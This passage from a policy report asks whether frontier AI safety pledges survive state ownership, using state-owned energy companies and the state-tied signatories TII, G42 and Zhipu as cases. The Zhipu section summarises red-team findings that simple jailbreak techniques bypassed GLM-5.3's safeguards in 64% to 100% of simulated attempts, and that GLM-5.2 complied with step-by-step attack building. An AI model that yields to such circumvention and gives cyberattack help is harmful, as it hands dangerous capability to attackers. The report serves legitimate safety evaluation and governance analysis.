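YPF was less open about the shale project itself. In 2013 it signed an agreement with Chevron to develop part of the field, then refused to give a senator the text. In 2015 Argentina's Supreme Court ordered YPF to disclose it. The Compact does not require members to publish their contracts, so YPF could keep the agreement secret and remain a member.

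### Uniper

Uniper was already partly state-owned, indirectly, before Germany took it over. Its majority owner was Fortum, a Finnish energy company in which Finland's government held just over half the shares. When Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices, and Germany rescued it by acquiring about 99% of its shares. The table compares Uniper's main voluntary promises before and after the takeover.

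| Promise | Before the German takeover | Under German ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutrality for the whole group, including suppliers and customers | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Carbon neutrality for emissions from its own plants and the energy it buys | By 2035, for power generation in Europe | By 2035 in the 2024 plan; by 2040 since 2025 |
| End of commercial coal power | About 2037 | By 2029 |
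| UN partnership on reporting and cutting methane emissions | Member since 2020 | Still a member |
| UN Global Compact | Not yet a member | Joined in June 2025 |

The first changes made Uniper's promises stricter. Real News Magazine's *Germany's Uniper pulls forward carbon neutrality goal to 2040* reported that the company brought its group-wide carbon neutrality target forward by ten years, eight months after the takeover. Uniper also joined new initiatives. Its *Our memberships, networks, and partners* lists a group founded in 2024 to examine environmental and human rights risks in gas supply chains, and describes the Global Compact as a way to make Uniper's existing work more systematic.

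The earlier coal date does not guarantee that the Datteln 4 plant will stop burning coal by then. Uniper's *Climate action* assumes that the company will sell the plant, as the European Commission required when it approved the rescue, and a buyer could keep burning coal there. Similarly, a government could move Tarn's shelved model to an agency that had never made the promise.

Uniper later loosened its climate plans. According to Industry & Energy, its 2024 transition plan still aimed for neutrality in its own emissions by 2035. That November, its finance chief, Jutta Doenges, said Uniper was less optimistic about the timing of a green hydrogen economy and would probably slow a planned US$8.7 billion investment in cleaner fuels (The Star's *Uniper to slow green overhaul* (2024)). In August 2025 the company cut its spending plan for 2030 by €3 billion because renewables and hydrogen were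 developing slowly, and S&P Global reported that Uniper had moved the 2035 target to 2040.

Uniper's chief executive, Michael Lewis, also said that the company would have more gas-fired plants by 2030 than it had expected "because the German government needs flexible capacity", Clean Energy Wire reported. Germany planned to support up to 20 gigawatts of new gas plants as a backup for wind and solar power. Of the three companies' explanations, this comes closest to an admission that the owner's policy affected a voluntary target.

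The government may not have made Uniper change the date. Germany planned to offer the support through auctions, and Uniper might have wanted it even under private ownership. S&P Global's comparison of European utilities also makes ownership look less important. E.ON, a private German company, eased one of its interim targets, while Statkraft, which Norway owns, brought one of its net-zero targets forward by ten years.

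Germany owns nearly all of Uniper and must sell most of it by 2028. Table.Media's *Nationalized power company* (2025) reported that the government did not plan to attach special climate requirements to the sale. Under that plan, the sale would not bind the next owner to Uniper's climate targets. A government that held an AI developer temporarily could likewise return it to private owners with a weaker safety framework and no duty to restore the old one.

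### Coal in the winter of 2022

The sharpest conflict between climate plans and energy supply came before Germany finished taking over Uniper. To save gas, Germany changed its law in July 2022 so that reserve coal plants could sell electricity again. In August, Uniper returned its Heyden 4 coal plant to the electricity market, more than a year and a half after it had stopped selling the plant's power.

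France made a similar choice. President Macron had promised to close the country's coal plants by 2022, but his government kept EDF's plant at Cordemais available for later winters because many of the company's nuclear reactors were out of service.

In both countries, plans to stop burning coal gave way to the need for electricity, but the companies kept their long-term climate targets. They could do so because a company can burn more coal for one winter and still become carbon neutral by 2035 or 2040. Tarn could not make up for a breach this way, because its promise not to deploy the shelved model would be broken as soon as the army used it.

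### EDF

EDF is a weaker test of state control, because France already owned 84% of it. The government offered €9.7 billion for the rest in July 2022, according to Power Technology, and completed the purchase in June 2023. The purchase mainly removed EDF's private shareholders and its stock market listing.

By then EDF had made several climate promises. Its *Universal Registration Document 2022* records a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 and 2030 targets certified by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets. EDF had also joined Business Ambition for 1.5°C, a campaign to limit global warming, but acknowledged that an outside body still had to validate its net-zero commitment.

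EDF kept its 2050 goal after the buyout. In November 2023, it announced new emissions targets for 2025, 2030 and 2035 (EDF, 2023). These partly replaced a target it had already met. ACT Initiative (2023), which assesses companies' climate plans, found that in 2022 EDF had already made the 50% cut it had planned for 2030. In the same announcement, EDF said that 99.87% of the votes at its 2022 shareholder meeting had backed its climate plan. The state cast most of those votes, so the figure reflects the government's support more than pressure from private investors.

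EDF's results also look good. Its *Act for a positive impact* (2024) reports that the company's direct emissions and those from the energy it bought were 29.3% lower in 2023 than in 2021. Full state ownership can explain little of that fall, because the state completed its purchase only halfway through 2023. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Électricité de France* later ranked the fully state-owned company fourth among 68 utilities.

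France gave climate urgency and energy independence as its reasons for buying out EDF, according to the company. Nuclear power, which provides most of EDF's electricity, serves both aims. France therefore had good reasons of its own to want low emissions, so EDF's record is weak evidence of how France would treat a promise that conflicted with its strategy.

### Evidence from larger samples

*Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) compared 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries between 2004 and 2017. It counted a company as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of the votes or freely traded shares. Its main measure was an environmental score from 0 to 100, relative to other companies in the same industry.

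State-owned companies averaged 59.3 points, against 53.0 for other companies. Controlling for country, industry, size, profitability and other differences narrowed the gap to 3.3 points. State-owned companies also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets, although fewer than half the observations included that figure. They did not have better corporate governance.

Governments might choose to own companies that are already cleaner, so Hsu and colleagues looked at companies where the government's recorded shareholding had risen by at least 25 percentage points in a year. These companies' environmental scores then improved more than those of other companies. Such a rise is the study's closest equivalent to a takeover, but the result probably rests on few companies, because state control rarely changed during the period.

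The study also found that the benefit of state ownership was smaller in companies with more business abroad, which fits the idea that governments care most about harm at home. A state that owned Tarn might care less about a model that attacked foreign computer networks than about one that endangered the state's own citizens. The benefit was greater when the chief executive was near retirement or had long held the job. The researchers took this as a sign that some of the benefit came from managers' personal preferences. That part might not last if a government replaced the managers.

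An earlier version of the study, Hsu, Liang and Matos (2018), used data up to 2014 and found the effect in Asia-Pacific and Latin America but no clear effect in Europe or North America. Almost no large listed companies in North America had state owners, so the study is a poor guide to what the United States would do.

Studies of China suggest the size of the state's stake matters. *State-owned Shareholders' Participation and Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance of Private Firms* reports that private companies had better environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance when state-owned shareholders invested in them. But *State Ownership, Managerial Political Ties and ESG Performance* reports that performance improved as the state's share rose up to a point, then worsened. If that pattern held elsewhere, a minority stake in Tarn might encourage good behaviour more than full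 nationalization would.

In 2016, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro used American records on air pollution and drinking water to show that government-owned facilities broke the law more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. Their results do not necessarily contradict those of Hsu and colleagues, because environmental scores give companies credit for voluntary policies as well as for obeying the law. None of these studies measured whether a company kept a particular promise after the state took it over.

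### What the OECD asks of a state owner

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published non-binding guidelines for governments that own companies. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) advises these governments to set clear expectations, give the company "full operational autonomy" to meet them, and stay out of its management. A government that changes its ownership policy should disclose the change and its reasons at the time, much as a signatory should under the Seoul revision clause.

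A new chapter on sustainability recommends that the owner set "concrete and ambitious" expectations, but only "where the state has sustainability goals". The company's board should turn those expectations into targets and publish its progress, and it may go beyond what the state expects. If a similar rule applied to AI, a government with no policy on dangerous models would have no expectations to set, though Tarn's board could still keep its own threshold.

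The chapter has no specific rule for voluntary codes that a company signed before the state acquired it, but the OECD wants state owners to respect the rights that outsiders have under the law or "through mutual agreements". That would cover Tarn's contract with its testing firm, but probably not Tarn's threshold promise.

The guidelines would also not apply to some of the takeovers that matter most for AI. They generally exclude companies in temporary conservatorship and bodies that carry out ordinary government functions, so they would cover a state-owned Tarn that sold AI services but not a laboratory inside a defence ministry.

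Even a government that follows the guidelines may not act as a single owner. An opinion article in illuminem describes a long-standing dispute over authority in France between the agency under the economy ministry that manages the state's shares in EDF and the directorate attached to the environment ministry that handles energy policy. Tarn could face a similar split if the finance ministry wanted revenue, the defence ministry wanted the shelved model, and a safety institute wanted both ministries to leave it alone.

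### How far the comparison reaches

The sustainability codes were easy for governments to accept, partly because they mainly required reports and distant targets. But Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is a promise not to do something, and it applies as soon as a model crosses the threshold. The energy companies' closest equivalent is the plan to stop using coal, and governments set such plans aside during electricity shortages.

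Publishing emissions data also reveals little that a rival army could use, whereas Tarn's test results could reveal a military capability. A government would therefore have a stronger reason to keep those results secret than YPF had to hide its agreement with Chevron.

Tarn's promise would be easier to keep in one respect, though, because leaving a finished model unused requires no new technology and costs little beyond lost revenue. Uniper needed billions of euros' worth of new equipment to meet its targets, and its plans depended on a hydrogen market that had not developed. A government that broke Tarn's promise could not plausibly say that keeping it had become technically impossible.

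Judging by the energy companies' records, a state owner would probably keep the parts of Tarn's framework that suited its own policy or required little sacrifice. Other governments could learn little from the mere fact that Tarn was still on the list of signatories. They would learn more by asking whether anyone had used the shelved model since the takeover, and whether an independent inspector could check the answer.

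## Signatories that already have state ties

Three of the twenty signatories already had close ties to a government when they signed: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and G42, both in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Because of those ties, they offer more direct evidence than the energy companies. They can show how developers close to a state treated a pledge they had made themselves, but not what happens to a pledge when a company changes owners, because no state has nationalized any of them.

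### Who owns and directs them

TII is a government research institute within the Advanced Technology Research Council, which Abu Dhabi's government set up in 2020 to direct the emirate's technology research. TII is best known for its Falcon language models, which anyone can download. It is the signatory most like Tarn's public laboratory, except that it never had private owners and it signed the pledge itself. TII's managers therefore can't say that they never agreed to the pledge, as a government that took over Tarn could.

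G42 has both state and private shareholders. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, holds a stake, as do the American investment firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. A minister's order to the board of a nationalized company might leave a record, but G42's chairman could pass on the government's wishes without anyone outside knowing whether he spoke as an official or as a businessman.

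Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, has state investors but is not a state company. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu, as have funds belonging to several Chinese local governments. In March 2025 alone, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million). In January 2025, the US government had restricted exports to Zhipu, accusing it of helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu rejected the accusation.

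### How many signatories have published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, indexes the signatories' safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table sorts the index's December 2025 list by country and state ties.

| Signatories | Framework published | No full framework |
|---|---|---|
| American | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Inflection AI |
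| Other countries, without close state ties | Cohere, Naver | 01.ai, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Close state ties | G42 | TII, Zhipu |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight signatories without a framework and treats all eight as having failed to honour their commitment. METR's list, the latest found that covers all twenty companies, is a year old, so any of the eight could have published one since.

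One of the three signatories with close state ties had published a framework, compared with eleven of the other seventeen. With so few signatories, this difference could easily be due to chance. If three of the twenty were picked at random, there would be a 34% chance that at most one of them had published a framework (392 of 1,140 possible combinations).

Country seems to matter more than state ties. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Among those nine, one in three had published, both with and without close state ties. None of the three Chinese signatories had published, which would happen only 5% of the time if three were picked at random from all 20 signatories. But anyone who looks at the results before choosing which groups to compare will probably find some pattern, so this isn't strong evidence either.

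The categories are also loose, and a broader definition of state ties would move several signatories that published into the last row. France's public investment bank has invested in Mistral AI, and South Korea's public pension fund owns shares in Samsung and Naver. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Mubadala and G42 helped found, has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

### What G42 promised

G42 announced its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing one. In its press release, G42 (2025) promised independent audits and a board to oversee compliance. According to G42's own summary, it had help from METR and from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management.

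METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes the framework's main provisions, among them thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. This threshold is close to Tarn's.

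G42 starts with simple benchmark tests. If its model scores below another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely under the threshold, G42 presumes its own is too. Otherwise it runs more detailed tests. This is a sensible way for a company behind the leaders to save effort, but it relies on a good evaluation of the other developer's model.

G42's framework requires stronger safeguards against misuse and theft for models with more dangerous abilities, with four levels for each type of safeguard. If G42 can't protect a model well enough against theft, it must pause further development. If it can't reach the required level of protection against misuse, the model's deployment "must be restricted". This is weaker than paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, under which a signatory would not deploy the model at all. G42 could restrict a model to a few customers, including the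 UAE's armed forces. The safeguards against misuse are meant to keep "bad actors" away from dangerous abilities, and G42 is unlikely to consider its own government a bad actor.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. Its members are G42's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. The state-owned newspaper Aletihad named all four, so it is clear who is responsible. But they are company officers and report serious breaches to the company's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework. The provisions that METR reproduces give the board no veto over that committee or the chairman.

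Outsiders review G42's framework every year to check that it is adequate and keeps up with industry standards. They could judge the rules sound without examining any particular decision to release a model. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, which would be more useful if they covered such decisions.

Under these provisions, G42 plans to work with government agencies on safety standards, and its highest security level is meant to resist state-backed thieves. The provisions do not cover an order from the UAE's own government to release a model. This is a serious gap because the country's national security adviser chairs G42, though a framework written for a private company could perhaps leave such orders out.

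*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. G42 scored 25% for having an executive in charge of risk, the same as Microsoft and Cohere, while most companies scored zero. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42, so they were not entirely independent on this point. G42's framework is vague about who can stop a release, but they found this fault across the industry, not only in a company with state ties.

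METR groups G42 with companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models and planned intensive testing only once their models neared the frontier. No case is publicly known in which G42's board restricted a model, so its promise to do so appears untested.

G42 had a strong commercial reason to look careful, because it needed American chips and Microsoft's cooperation, and American officials worried that its technology might reach China. In November 2025 the US government approved a large sale of advanced chips to G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Those requirements gave the US government much more leverage over G42 than the Seoul pledge did, because the government could refuse to approve the next sale.

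### What Zhipu did with a dangerous model

Zhipu's best-documented safety decision came in August 2026. It announced that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Weights are the files that let anyone run and modify a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that it gave selected security partners controlled access.

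ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quoted a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights. So a signatory can act on part of the pledge without having published a framework.

The delay was a modest step, however, since it restricted the weights only temporarily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that subscribers could already use the model through Zhipu's own service, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of such attacks.

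The model was out by late September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in the previous model, GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tests that involved building an attack step by step. CAISI added that people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.

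It is hard to judge whether Zhipu broke paragraph IV, because the promise to hold back a model depends on a threshold, and METR's index had no framework from Zhipu that might set one. Without a threshold, Zhipu could call almost any model acceptable, and a state that took over Zhipu could do the same without loosening the company's rules. The state would not gain exclusive control over GLM-5.3, though, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

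The Chinese government did not need its shares to put pressure on Zhipu. In July 2026, officials met Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss barring foreigners from the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited by Forkast. Alibaba and ByteDance are private companies, so state investment can't explain why officials met them. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought new rules might be imminent.

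Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, publicly took the other side, arguing that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 within about two months. State investors evidently did not stop Tang from disagreeing with a policy under discussion, but outsiders do not know whether he could have refused an order.

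### Why some signatories published nothing

Lack of money is a poor explanation for why Zhipu has not published a full safety framework. Magic, a small start-up, published a framework, while the much larger IBM and Samsung did not publish a full one. Zhipu had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, so it could afford to write one.

Distance from the most advanced models is a better explanation for TII. The Seoul text covers AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and Falcon has fallen well behind them. TII might reasonably have seen little point in setting thresholds that its models would not reach for years. But the promise to publish had no exception for developers that fell behind, and G42 wrote a framework for models it had not yet built. This doesn't explain Zhipu's case, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about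 as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

Inflection AI had largely changed its business before it signed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid for a licence to its models, and two months later what remained of the company signed in Seoul. It had an earlier text, "Our policy on frontier safety", which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites. 01.ai had likewise given up training the largest models by the time it signed.

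Mistral AI may have written a framework without publishing it. The company signed the EU's code of practice, and Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A confidential document would help the regulator, but it would not by itself fulfill the Seoul promise to publish.

Chinese rules may have mattered more to Zhipu than the Seoul commitments. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and security, and many must first pass a security assessment. The rules exempt models that developers do not offer to the public in China, so they would not restrain an army's private use of one. In December 2024, Zhipu and sixteen other Chinese companies also signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the industry ministry. They promised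 to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and protect data. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments but did not require companies to publish thresholds at which they would stop, so Zhipu could satisfy Chinese officials without producing the document it had promised in Seoul.

AI45Lab, the safety group at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published a framework with thresholds and a technical report that applies it, so Chinese rules and state money do not make such a document impossible. The laboratory never signed the Seoul commitments. TII and Zhipu did, but according to METR's list, neither had published such a framework.

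### Whether any government has treated a signature as its own

No government is known to have described a developer's signature in Seoul as a commitment of its own. Zhipu signed the companies' text at the summit, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China did not join the governments' Seoul Declaration. The UAE joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, but the statement did not adopt the promises of TII or G42. When G42 published its framework, Aletihad presented the promises as the company's.

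TII is the hardest case because part of the UAE's government arguably signed. But even if TII is a state organ, a research institute that joined a list of companies probably had neither the authority nor the intention to make international promises for the country. AGORA even classifies the Seoul commitments as a document proposed by a private-sector company.

Another government could ask the UAE's foreign minister now, without waiting for a dangerous model, whether the country considers itself bound by TII's signature and which threshold applies.
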